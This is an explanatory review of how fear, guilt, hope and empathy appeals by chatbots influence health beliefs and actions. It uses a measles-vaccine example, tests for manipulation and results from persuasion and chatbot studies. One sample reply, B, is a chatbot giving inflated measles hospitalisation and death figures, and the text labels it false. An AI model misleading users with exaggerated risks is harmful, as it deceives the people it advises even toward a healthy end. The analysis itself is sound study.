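# Emotional appeals by AI that push users toward accurate beliefs or healthy actions

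## What is an emotional appeal toward a true belief or a healthy action?

An emotional appeal is a message meant to change what someone believes or does by evoking, naming or responding to a feeling. Cigarette packets carry pictures of damaged lungs for this purpose, and doctors, teachers and parents make emotional appeals in conversation. Chatbots now make them too, for instance when someone asks about a vaccine, a drinking habit or a conspiracy theory. Few people would defend an emotional appeal that leads to a false belief or a bad choice, but appeals that lead to a true belief or a healthy action are harder to classify, because the usual ways of telling manipulation from honest influence give conflicting results in these cases.

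### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a person's belief or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it in much the same way and treats manipulation as a part of it. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the usual contrast is between manipulation, coercion and "rational persuasion", which works by facts and arguments. The broad sense suits emotional appeals better because we can call a message persuasion before deciding whether anything is wrong with it.

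Manipulation is influence that has some fault other than the use of force. This definition doesn't specify the fault because philosophers disagree about what it is. Some scholars use the word without implying any fault. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss, for example, has used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. But people who call a message manipulative are normally complaining about it, and readers of a study that counts manipulative messages will assume that those messages are bad.

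Intention is a further difficulty. For Akbulut and colleagues, a manipulator *deliberately* gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an earlier paper on AI systems that communicate in language, holds that such a system's behaviour can be manipulative without any intent to manipulate. The word "tries" in the definition of an emotional appeal needs a similarly loose reading. A chatbot "tries" in this sense if its wording is suited to stir or respond to a feeling, and so to influence the reader.

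Emotional appeals and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same thing. The encyclopedia entry opens with ten everyday tactics commonly called manipulation, including making someone feel guilty about a preference and heightening a fear to change someone's mind. *Alignment of Language Agents* applies both tactics to an AI system trying to get a person to do one thing when the person wants to do another, but cautions that not everyone would call them manipulative. Making someone feel guilty about a preference may not be manipulation at all if what they prefer is seriously immoral. Many other emotional appeals raise little suspicion. For example, a graphic film about texting while driving isn't obviously manipulative, even if it gives its audience no new information. The same is true of using the Golden Rule to get people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of what they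 are about to do.

### Fear, guilt, hope and empathy

In a fear appeal, the speaker warns that something bad will or may happen unless the listener acts. In a guilt appeal, the speaker points to the listener's own wrongdoing or neglect. The wrong can lie in the future, as when the speaker asks a driver to picture an accident he might cause, so the listener often feels guilty in advance. In a hope appeal, the speaker points to a good outcome, which must be within reach because a cure that nobody can get gives no reason for hope.

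An empathic appeal acknowledges or claims to share the listener's feelings in the course of persuading. It sits a little oddly beside the others. Fear, guilt and hope are names for what the listener is supposed to feel, while "empathic" describes something the speaker does. (Asking a listener to feel for some third person is a different move, and it often shades into a guilt appeal.)

### Five replies to one parent

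Suppose the parent of a one-year-old asks a chatbot whether to put off the child's measles vaccine. In the United States this is a live question. According to Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's measles elimination status on 17 November 2026, and vaccine coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in 2019–2020 to 92.4% in 2025–2026. The vaccine in question is MMR, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The chatbot might give any one of these replies:

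- A (fear, accurate risks): "Please don't wait, because measles can kill a child. About one in five unvaccinated people who catch it in the US end up in hospital, and of every thousand infected children, one to three die."
- B (fear, inflated risks): "Please don't wait, because measles can kill a child. About four in five unvaccinated people who catch it in the US end up in hospital, and of every thousand infected children, about fifty die."
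- C (guilt): "If you wait and your child catches measles, she could pass it to a baby too young for the vaccine. Think how you would feel, knowing that you could have prevented it."
- D (hope): "You can protect her now. One dose is 93% effective against measles and two doses are 97% effective, and for most people the protection lasts for life."
- E (empathy, then facts): "I would be worried too. About one in five unvaccinated people who catch measles in the US end up in hospital, one dose of the vaccine is 93% effective, and serious side effects are rare."

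The hospital and death figures in A come from *Measles Symptoms and Complications*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated in August 2026. This year's case counts support the death figure. By 3 December the CDC had confirmed 6,943 cases, with 775 patients in hospital and 12 deaths, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). That is 1.7 deaths per thousand cases, or 2.2 with the 15 deaths that Parkinson reports from state health departments.

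The hospital figure of "one in five" fits less well. Only 11% of confirmed patients, about one in nine, went to hospital in 2026. Vaccinated patients can't explain the gap, since about 97% of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose status was unknown. The rate among under-fives was higher, at 17% in late November, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). The share also varies from year to year. The CDC (2026) gives 40% for 2024, but that is based on only 285 cases and includes patients admitted for isolation. So "one in five" is a fair round figure for a one-year-old but rather high for the average patient this year. Reply A still counts as the accurate one, though a more careful chatbot would add the lower number.

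B is wrong by any of these counts. Its hospital figure is four times the CDC's, and its death figure is 17 to 50 times too high. A chatbot could give that death figure deliberately or by confusing deaths with pneumonia cases. The CDC estimates that up to one in twenty children with measles, or fifty in a thousand, gets pneumonia.

C depends on the vaccine schedule. The CDC's *Measles Vaccination* puts the first dose at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years. "Too young" needs a qualification, because the CDC's *Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccine* allows babies at higher risk an early dose from six months, for example before travel abroad or where a health department recommends it during an outbreak. The early dose protects less well. HealthDay's *Boosters And Zero Doses* (2026) reports a new review that found 58% effectiveness when the dose is given before nine months of age and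 83% from nine to eleven months. Babies under six months are too young even for the early dose, and the antibodies they got from their mothers fade during the first months of life.

The effectiveness figures in D and E also come from the CDC. Roughly, 93% effective means that vaccinated people catch measles 93% less often than similar unvaccinated people. These figures are central estimates from studies whose results vary a good deal. The CDC's *Measles Vaccine Recommendations* for clinicians gives ranges of 39% to 100% for one dose and 67% to 100% for two.

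None of the five replies gives the chance of catching measles. The risks in A, B and E apply to a person who already has it. The chance of catching it depends heavily on where the family lives, and for most children it is low in any one year. Parkinson says about 280,000 American kindergartners are at risk, compared with fewer than 7,000 confirmed cases at all ages in 2026. Even a reply with correct figures involves a choice about which risk to mention.

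### What the parent feels, what the speaker expresses, and what is true

Discussions of emotional appeals often run together the emotion a message evokes, the emotion its speaker expresses, and the factual claim it makes.

The evoked emotion is a state of the parent, and A may frighten one parent and merely annoy another. A researcher who has only the transcript can see which emotion the wording is suited to evoke, but has to ask or measure to learn what the parent felt. The expressed emotion is in the text itself. E contains "I would be worried too", whereas A expresses none of the speaker's feelings, although A is probably the more frightening of the two. Expressed worry doesn't have to produce worry, since a parent who reads E may be relieved that her fear got a serious answer. The factual claim is true or false regardless of what anyone feels.

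Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Both statements give the same fact but presumably evoke different feelings. A and B evoke the same feeling with different facts. A and E give the same hospital figure, but the speaker expresses something different in each.

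Distinguishing them helps identify what someone is objecting to. Someone who dislikes E may object to a machine claiming to have a feeling, and checking the medical figures will not answer that objection. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for ideal democratic persuasion that forbid appeals to emotions the persuader does not share. This rule concerns the speaker, so it would apply to A even though the CDC supports every number in it.

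### Five tests for manipulation

When people call an influence manipulative, they usually have one of these tests in mind:

- It bypasses reason: the influence gets around the person's capacity to weigh considerations for and against.
- It misleads: the influence gives the person a false belief, a bad reason or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation.
- It hides its aim: the person cannot easily see how someone is influencing her, or what for.
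- It applies pressure: the influence makes refusal costly or uncomfortable, while still leaving the person a choice.
- It harms the person: she ends up worse off for having gone along.

Each idea has serious backing. Akbulut and colleagues base their definition on bypassing or weakening reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the other ideas through the literature. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King defended an account of manipulation as pressure, using a medical case. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug the patient needs, and the patient, intimidated but unconvinced, takes it. They call this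 manipulation even though the drug is good for the patient.

Harm is the only outcome criterion, which means it judges influence by whether the result harms or benefits the person. The rest are process criteria, which judge influence by how it works on her. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. Lawmakers have given harm more weight. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

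All five replies favour vaccination now, as the CDC recommends. A and B are the most alike, with the same fear, the same sentences and no expressed feeling in either. If one parent reads A, another reads B, and both have their children vaccinated, the children get the same protection. But the parent who read B has acted on the false belief that measles kills at least 17 times as many infected children as it actually does.

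A harm test based only on the child's health cannot distinguish A from B, but a test for whether the message misleads can, from the figures alone. Whether the bypassing test can depends on how fear affects a person's thinking, which philosophers disagree about. On one view, which we can call the reason-tracking view, an emotion can respond to a real consideration, so evoking it can be a way of giving a reason. On the bypassing view, influencing people through emotion gets around their capacity to reason. False figures cannot be the only possible objection to these appeals, because C contains no figures and nothing false, yet many people who accept D would still hesitate over C.

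## How do fear, guilt, hope and empathy change what people believe and do?

Whether someone objects to the guilt in reply C or accepts the fear in reply A depends partly on how guilt and fear affect readers. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on this since the early 1950s, mostly with leaflets, films, advertisements and conversations with doctors. They have studied fear far more than guilt, hope or empathy.

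### Fear in Witte's model

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992, and it is still one of the most widely used accounts of fear appeals. In the model, a person who encounters a frightening message makes two judgements, one after the other.

A parent reading a warning about measles first judges the threat by considering how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her or her child (susceptibility). If she thinks measles is mild, or that her child will never be exposed to it, she isn't frightened and has little reason to read on.

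If the threat does frighten the parent, she then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy). If she thinks both are true, she deals with the danger itself. Witte called this danger control, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) gives seeking information and deciding to vaccinate as examples. If she is frightened but thinks she can't avert the danger, she tries to control her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the disease or rejecting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* also counts reactance, an often angry resistance to being pushed, as a form of fear control. These responses may make her feel better, but they don't protect her child from the disease.

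Researchers worried about defensive reactions before the model existed. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces this worry to Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who reported in 1953 that anxious audiences stopped paying attention, turned against the communicator, or forgot and denied what they had heard. Some researchers inferred that fear persuades people up to a moderate level, then puts them off. In Witte's account, a strong threat is not a problem as long as people believe they can deal with it.

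By this standard, reply A is an incomplete fear appeal. It stresses how severe measles is but leaves out the child's chance of catching it and how well the vaccine works. Reply D, the hope appeal, covers how well the vaccine works, so A and D together would come closer to Witte's standard than either does alone.

### What the fear experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals up to that time, pooling 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. Each sample compared people who got a more frightening message with people who got a milder one, a neutral one or none. The two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so the average person who got a more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. This effect is small, but it may still be worthwhile for a health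 campaign that reaches millions of people.

Fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help, and when they stressed both how serious the threat was and how likely it was to affect them. They also worked better when the audience included more women, and when the recommended action was a one-time step, such as getting vaccinated, rather than an ongoing habit, such as exercising.

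Tannenbaum and colleagues' data supported the claim that fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement, but not the stronger claim that they backfire without one. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

The review identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion is based on averages over groups of studies, so fear appeals could still have bad results with particular audiences. In one of the included experiments, for example, Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts (1966) found a large effect in the wrong direction among 52 smokers (d = −1.57). Samples that small can produce extreme results in either direction, so this result doesn't prove that the appeal backfired.

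*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used a much stricter standard, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was also high. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives the size of that effect as d = 0.31. It also cites the earlier paper's overall effect on behaviour, d = 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

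The two analyses disagree about frightening messages that don't say how to avoid the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues find that these messages still do a little good, while Peters and colleagues find that they have no effect on behaviour. Neither analysis settles the matter. Peters and colleagues had only six studies to draw on. Tannenbaum and colleagues had more, but their main figure combines behaviour with attitudes and intentions. They do report that separate analyses of the three gave consistent results.

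Bigsby and Albarracín then examined which kind of efficacy information helps. They left attitudes out and pooled 158 comparisons, with 19,736 participants, that measured intentions, behaviour or both. Fear appeals had more effect when they stated that the recommended action works. Telling people they could do it, or explaining how, made no detectable difference. This contradicts part of Witte's model and an earlier meta-analysis in which she and Mike Allen found that both kinds of statement help. Perhaps describing a skill helps people less than teaching it does. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote both reviews, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that training people in the skills they need would usually work better.

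There is very little evidence on whether fear appeals change vaccination behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, in which fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups were equally likely to get vaccinated. An older tetanus experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues (2009), which used medical records, had more encouraging results. Tannenbaum and colleagues list effects of 0.59 and 0.52 for the experiment's two samples, but these figures combine intentions with behaviour and come from 92 people.

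Similarly, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found that threatening road-safety messages made people much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64) but did not significantly change how they drove in laboratory tests.

Researchers seldom check whether fear itself persuades people. Only 71 of the 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* measured fear directly, and most researchers did so only to confirm that the message was frightening. A message like A also contains information, and a parent might act on the hospital figure while feeling calm. Most of these experiments don't provide evidence about what happens between the message and the decision, so they can't show that fear appeals persuade by getting around reason.

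### Guilt, blame and reactance

Guilt motivates people to make up for what they have done. On the usual account, a person feels guilty when she sees that someone has been or will be harmed and that her own conduct falls short of her standards. The feeling is unpleasant, and making amends relieves it. In Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis of experiments on real wrongdoing, people who had just done something wrong were more willing to comply with a request (a correlation of 0.28), which fits this account.

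Guilt appeals are harder to use, because the speaker must first persuade listeners that they are at fault. O'Keefe found that more explicit guilt appeals evoked more guilt but persuaded less. The correlation between explicitness and persuasion was −0.26. Although it came from only five studies, it is a clear reason not to assume that more guilt means more persuasion.

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 experiments on guilt appeals with 7,512 participants. The overall effect was g = 0.19 (g is d corrected for small samples). This somewhat overstates how much guilt appeals change what people believe and do, because it counts feeling guilty as an outcome, and that effect was the largest, at 0.46. The effect was 0.29 on intentions, 0.16 on behaviour and 0.14 on attitudes.

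Blaming the listener seems to weaken a guilt appeal. Messages that only described a victim's suffering had an average effect of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for messages that held the listener responsible. The difference became uncertain once Peng and colleagues adjusted for other features of the messages, but its direction matches O'Keefe's result. Appeals that suggested a way to make amends did better than those that didn't, though only three studies used appeals without a suggestion. The average effect on health outcomes was about zero, but that estimate comes from only two studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Xu and Guo found moderate effects on health outcomes, partly because it included messages that weren't designed to evoke guilt.

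Reactance is the most likely explanation for the harmful effects of blame. According to the theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose want to take it back, for instance by rejecting the advice or doing the opposite. Researchers long disagreed about how to measure this state. For *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), James Dillard and Lijiang Shen gave students messages about flossing or drinking, some worded more forcefully than others, and recorded their anger and their thoughts as they read. The model that best fit the data treated reactance as anger and counterarguing intertwined. Forceful wording made readers feel that their freedom was under threat. This led to anger and objections, which were associated with less favourable attitudes and weaker intentions.

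A meta-analysis by Turner and Rains found that guilt appeals raise anger, which is half of reactance, about as reliably as they raise guilt, with medium effects on both. Peng and colleagues suggest reactance as one possible reason why stressing the listener's control might backfire, but they didn't test it. Fear appeals can provoke reactance too, and wording probably matters as much as the choice of emotion. For example, "Please don't wait" leaves the parent freer to decide than "you must not wait".

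Reply C asks the parent to imagine herself causing a baby's illness, which is close to the explicit kind of appeal that works poorly. Describing only the danger to babies too young for the vaccine would give her the same facts and, on this evidence, would probably be more persuasive.

### Hope

Amy Chadwick's *Toward a Theory of Persuasive Hope* (2015) gives the most detailed account of hope appeals. She argues that people feel hope when they judge that an outcome is important, fits their goals, would make the future better and is possible. To test this, she gave 245 students one of 16 versions of a message about climate protection, each strong or weak on each of the four points. If the account is right, a persuader who wants to evoke hope has to give people grounds for these judgements rather than just sound cheerful.

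Hope may also help fear appeals work. In *Uplifting Fear Appeals*, Robin Nabi and Jessica Myrick (2019) argued that the threat evokes fear while the efficacy statement evokes hope. They reanalysed two datasets on sun-safety messages and found that people who felt more hope had stronger intentions to protect themselves, even after accounting for fear, and that this depended partly on self-efficacy. But they measured hope after the message rather than varying it experimentally, so people who already meant to use sunscreen may have felt more hopeful for that reason.

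Nabi has also proposed that the order of emotions matters, so a message that moves from fear to hope should persuade better than one that stays with fear. She calls this emotional flow. In the 2026 HPV vaccination study mentioned above, which tested the idea with college students, the students' perceptions of the vaccine predicted their intentions better than emotional flow did.

The closest thing to a large pooled test is research on framing, which compares messages about the benefits of acting with messages about the disadvantages of not acting. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Nan and O'Keefe of 32 vaccination studies. Neither frame had an overall advantage, though parents deciding for their children responded slightly better to messages about the disadvantages. A message about benefits isn't quite a hope appeal, since people can read about a benefit without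 feeling hopeful, but the result gives no reason to expect D to persuade our parent better than A.

Hope appeals can fail by promising too much. Nan cites work by Petersen and colleagues in which vague, overly reassuring messages about vaccines did not raise acceptance and may have lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks sometimes reduced acceptance at first but strengthened trust in health authorities. Reply D avoids vagueness by giving definite figures, but unlike Reply E, it does not mention side effects.

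### Empathy in conversations about vaccines

Researchers have studied empathic appeals mainly as a way of conducting a whole conversation. The best known method is motivational interviewing, which began as a treatment for substance abuse. In a vaccine consultation, the doctor builds trust, finds out what matters most to the patient, asks permission before offering information on that concern, and then makes clear that the decision is up to the patient. Throughout, the doctor tries to draw out the patient's own reasons for changing. *The AIMS approach* cites a finding by Gagneur and colleagues that caregivers were more willing to vaccinate after a session of this kind.

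The empathetic refutational interview is a newer method in which the doctor disagrees more openly. She asks about the patient's concerns and listens for the "attitude root", the fear, value or identity that makes a false claim attractive. She then affirms what she honestly can without endorsing the claim, explains why the claim is wrong without challenging the attitude root, and gives the facts about the vaccine. If a parent distrusts drug companies, for example, the doctor might agree that it is sensible to ask who profits, and then correct a specific falsehood about how the vaccine was tested.

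Holford and colleagues (2024) tested empathetic refutation in online experiments, where people judged a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) reports that vaccine-hesitant participants in those experiments found the doctor more compelling and trusted her more when she refuted a claim with empathy than when she gave a general refutation or one tailored to the patient's concern but without empathy. The comparison with the tailored refutation comes close to isolating the effect of empathy, but these outcomes were opinions of a simulated doctor.

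Fasce and colleagues then tested both methods with general practitioners in Romania. They split thirty doctors into three groups: one trained in refutational interviewing, one trained in motivational interviewing and one given no training. The doctors talked to 334 hesitant patients about flu or HPV vaccines. Patients' willingness to get vaccinated rose by 1.79 points with refutational interviewing, 1.26 with motivational interviewing and 0.43 with untrained doctors.

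These raw gains overstate the effect. Patients in the refutational group started much less willing (4.20, against 5.39 in the control group), so they had more room to rise. After adjusting for this and for differences between doctors, the researchers estimated final willingness at 6.24 for refutational interviewing, 6.06 for motivational interviewing and 5.46 for the control group. Only the refutational result differed significantly from the control group's, and neither method had a significant effect on attitudes. Booked appointments rose significantly with motivational interviewing, by 34%, but the 28% rise with refutational interviewing fell just short of significance. Patients reported the bookings themselves, and the study didn't check how many went on to have the injection.

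Interviews with the doctors raise other doubts. One in the refutational group admitted choosing whom to talk to, which makes the groups harder to compare. Another, trained in motivational interviewing, had given up contradicting patients and instead agreed with them ("I always say: 'Yes, it's true'") before offering another side of the problem. A speaker making an empathic appeal can mean to affirm a feeling but end up affirming a false belief, which the refutational method forbids. Some doctors also compared the methods to sales techniques and saw them as ways to "manipulate" patients in the right direction.

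Reply E uses only a little of either method. It opens by expressing shared worry but includes no question about what is bothering the parent, so its facts can't be tailored to her concern. The Romanian results come from trained doctors in longer conversations than their patients were used to, and a single sympathetic sentence may have much less effect.

### Emotion in corrections of false beliefs

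An emotional message can correct a false belief but fail to prompt action, or the reverse. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment very close to our example. They gave 1,759 American parents either one of four messages about the MMR vaccine or an unrelated text. One message corrected the false claim that the vaccine causes autism, and another described in plain language the diseases it prevents. The other two were emotional. One showed photographs of sick children, and the other told a mother's story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

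None of the four messages increased parents' intention to vaccinate a future child. The plain correction reduced belief that vaccines cause autism, but it also lowered intention to vaccinate among the parents least favourable to vaccines. Parents who saw the photographs were more likely to say that vaccines cause autism, and those who read the story were more likely to expect serious side effects. Perhaps these two emotional messages made parents afraid of the vaccine as well as the disease, since both fears are about children coming to harm.

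Zachary Horne and colleagues (2015) got a more favourable result in *Countering Antivaccination Attitudes*. They randomly assigned 315 participants to a refutation of the claim that vaccines cause autism, an unrelated text, or material that combined a mother's account of her child's measles with photographs and short warnings. The measles material improved attitudes to vaccines more than the refutation did. Because participants saw its three parts together, the factual warnings may explain some of the improvement. Horne and colleagues measured attitudes, while Nyhan and colleagues found no gain in intentions, so both results could be right.

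Angeline Sangalang, Yotam Ophir and Joseph Cappella (2019) varied the emotion more directly in *The Potential for Narrative Correctives to Combat Misinformation*. They wrote stories that corrected misinformation about organic tobacco and gave them happy, angry, sad or frightening endings. The stories reduced false beliefs with or without an emotional ending. Those with emotional endings did better than a simple correction mainly at changing how favourably people felt about the product. Ullrich Ecker, Lucy Butler and Anne Hamby (2020), in *You Don't Have to Tell a Story!*, found that corrections in story form worked no better than plain ones. Designers of text chatbots have a further reason for caution, because in a meta-analysis that Nan describes, health stories in audio or video changed attitudes and behaviour but printed ones had no significant effect.

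### How the four compare

| Appeal | Size of effect | Results for behaviour | Known side effects | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | d = 0.29 for attitudes, intentions and behaviour together | Positive when efficacy is high, otherwise doubtful | Avoidance, denial, reactance, fear of the vaccine itself | Many experiments, but few measured fear |
| Guilt | g = 0.19 overall, 0.29 for intentions | g = 0.16 | Anger, and weaker persuasion when the message blames the listener | 26 studies, only two of them on health |
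| Hope | No comparable estimate; benefit frames have no overall advantage | Little evidence | Loss of trust if the reassurance is vague | Few experiments, some only correlational |
| Empathy | Final willingness of 6.24 against 5.46 in one field test | More booked appointments, significant for motivational interviewing only | Agreement with a false belief | Field evidence, but empathy comes mixed with other techniques |

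These results can't be used to rank the emotions because the studies made different comparisons. Most fear experiments compared a frightening message with a milder one, whereas the guilt experiments used neutral messages as the comparison and the Romanian study used ordinary consultations. A weak appeal can look strong if it is compared with something even less persuasive. Stated intentions also tend to overstate what people do, since parents who intend to vaccinate still have to make the appointment and keep it.

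There is stronger evidence on how to write each appeal than on which emotion to use. A fear appeal is more persuasive when it includes a true statement that the recommended action works, and a guilt appeal is probably more persuasive when it doesn't accuse the reader. These changes make the message more informative or less forceful, so fewer people would call the more persuasive version manipulative.

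## What happens when a chatbot uses emotion to encourage a healthy action?

Results from leaflets, films and human doctors may not carry over to chatbots. Parents can't ask a leaflet questions, and they may take a doctor's worry more seriously than worry expressed by a chatbot. A few researchers have tested chatbots by varying the emotion in their messages and measuring how people respond.

The older chatbots in these experiments picked from answers that people had written in advance. Newer ones use language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to write each reply.

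### Fear and hope

Wang and Peng (2023), in *Striking an Emotional Chord*, compared fear and hope using four chatbots that talked to people about sunscreen and skin cancer. Two used fear, stressing the dangers of ultraviolet radiation, and two used hope. In each pair, one chatbot was humanlike and the other plain. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *How Chatbots Can Effectively Communicate Science Information*, the humanlike version had a smiling avatar with a headset, used "I" and "we", and addressed people by name, while the plain version appeared only as speech bubbles. A second experiment made the same comparisons with messages about biodiversity loss and a request to donate to the World Wildlife Fund.

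In both experiments, fear persuaded people more than hope when the chatbot was humanlike, but less when it was plain. Wang and Peng suggest that a friendly chatbot makes the risk seem smaller, so a hopeful message from it sounds too lighthearted to act on. Their data give this explanation only limited support, because people's sense of personal risk helped explain the effect of the fear appeals but not of the hope appeals.

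Every chatbot in these experiments used one emotion or the other, so the results don't show whether either emotion works better than a plain statement of the facts. The experiments also don't fully separate the effect of emotion from that of information, because a message about danger contains different information from a message about a good outcome. The reported results cover only people's intentions to use more sunscreen or to donate.

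Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, kept the facts more constant. They had ChatGPT write 500-word messages about the same five lesser-known harms of smoking, including blindness and hip fractures, in either a "serious and somber" or a humorous tone. They then randomly assigned 480 American smokers to read one of these messages or a ChatGPT essay on how tobacco grows. The smokers did not talk with the chatbot.

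The somber messages frightened smokers more than the humorous ones (2.45 against 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5) and led them to rate their own risk of the five conditions higher. But smokers who read the somber messages had no stronger intention to quit than those who read the humorous messages or the essay. A fear score of 2.45 is low, and one reading may be too little to change a habit. The messages also focused on the harms of smoking rather than on how to quit, a weakness according to Witte's model. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the text in 2023, so today's models might write something more frightening or more useful.

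Chang and colleagues also measured whether readers felt pushed, using items such as "The message tried to manipulate me". All the anti-smoking messages scored higher than the essay about tobacco plants, but the somber ones scored no higher than the humorous ones. The smokers seem to have objected to being lectured about smoking, rather than to fear in particular. They argued less with the somber messages, perhaps because jokes about going blind struck them as inappropriate. Readers found a message slightly less credible when told that an AI had written it than when human experts were named as the source, but the difference in source had no detectable effect on fear, perceived risk or intentions.

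### Empathy

The first careful test of empathy in a vaccine chatbot predates current language models. VaccinChat, built at the University of Antwerp, matched each question about COVID-19 vaccines to a prepared answer. Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues tested it in *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (2023). In the early summer of 2021, they asked 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults to talk to it for three to five minutes. For about half of them, many of the answers included phrases such as "I understand your concern" and reminders that vaccination was their own choice. The others got the same answers without these additions. The researchers also varied whether a well-known vaccinologist or a group of ordinary people endorsed the chatbot, but this made no difference.

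This design tests the chatbot's style separately from its facts, but it tests empathy and respect for the user's freedom to decide together. The combination had no overall benefit. People who saw the phrases did not feel more understood or freer to choose (2.94 against 3.05 on a five-point scale). They were less willing to use the chatbot again (3.15 against 3.45), but the difference was not statistically significant.

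When more than about 4% of the chatbot's answers were "I don't understand", people who saw the phrases felt less free and less understood than people who didn't. People are probably irritated when a chatbot claims to understand their concern and its next answer shows that it doesn't. However, only 44 of the 196 participants ever received an "I don't understand", and three other measures of the chatbot's performance, including its share of correct answers, showed no such pattern. The resulting effect on people's intention to get vaccinated, measured straight after the chat, was marginal. Language models seldom reply that they don't understand, so this failure matters less now, though a fluent answer to the wrong question might be just as irritating.

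Empathy made a smoking cessation chatbot more pleasant to use, but not clearly more persuasive. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 229 smokers to one of two chatbots, both with responses written by people. The empathic one used motivational interviewing, as some of the Romanian doctors did. The other was confrontational. If a smoker said he only smoked socially, for instance, it challenged him with facts about the risks, then urged him to quit.

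Smokers rated the empathic chatbot better overall, mainly for the experience of using it, but He and colleagues found no added evidence that it motivates people to quit. Intention to quit and confidence rose with both chatbots, but the study had no group that used neither, so we can't tell how much of the rise the chatbots caused. The confrontational chatbot also gave smokers more unrequested facts about risk, so differences between the two could come from content as well as emotion. The two sessions took about 15 minutes in total, with a short break between them, and the researchers measured intentions after each. An earlier study they cite compared a motivational chatbot with a neutral one and found no significant difference.

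A third experiment used compassion for other people rather than sympathy for the user. *Testing behaviour change with an artificial intelligence chatbot* (van Baal, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 59 people in Melbourne during the city's second COVID-19 wave in 2020. The chatbot showed one group a wordless animation, set to emotive music, of a family painfully separated by the virus. A second group saw an animation about how fast infections multiply, and a third saw neither.

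Compared with people who saw no animation, people who saw the family came to think getting tested was more important. They were not detectably more likely to say they would get tested themselves, but only 25 people across the three groups answered that question. The groups also used the chatbot one after another, so the news on the day could have affected their answers. Since the emotion came from a film, the result is little evidence of what a chatbot can do with words.

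### Language models and vaccine-hesitant parents

Trials of chatbots that run on language models have been larger, but they have mostly tested the chatbot as a whole. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, or who weren't sure whether they had. HPV is a virus that can cause cervical and throat cancer. One group read nothing, another read their government's vaccine information for at least three minutes, and two others talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The chatbot was told to encourage vaccination and was given the parent's main reason for holding back. For one group it wrote in the model's usual style, often with bullet points, and for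 the other it kept to three conversational sentences at a time.

Immediately afterwards, parents in all three groups were more willing to vaccinate than parents who had read nothing. The effect was d = 0.53 for the government information, 0.48 for the chatbot in its usual style and 0.33 for the conversational one. After 45 days, only the government information still had an effect, and it was small (d = 0.17). No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who had read nothing, though 45 days is not long to arrange an appointment and the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference.

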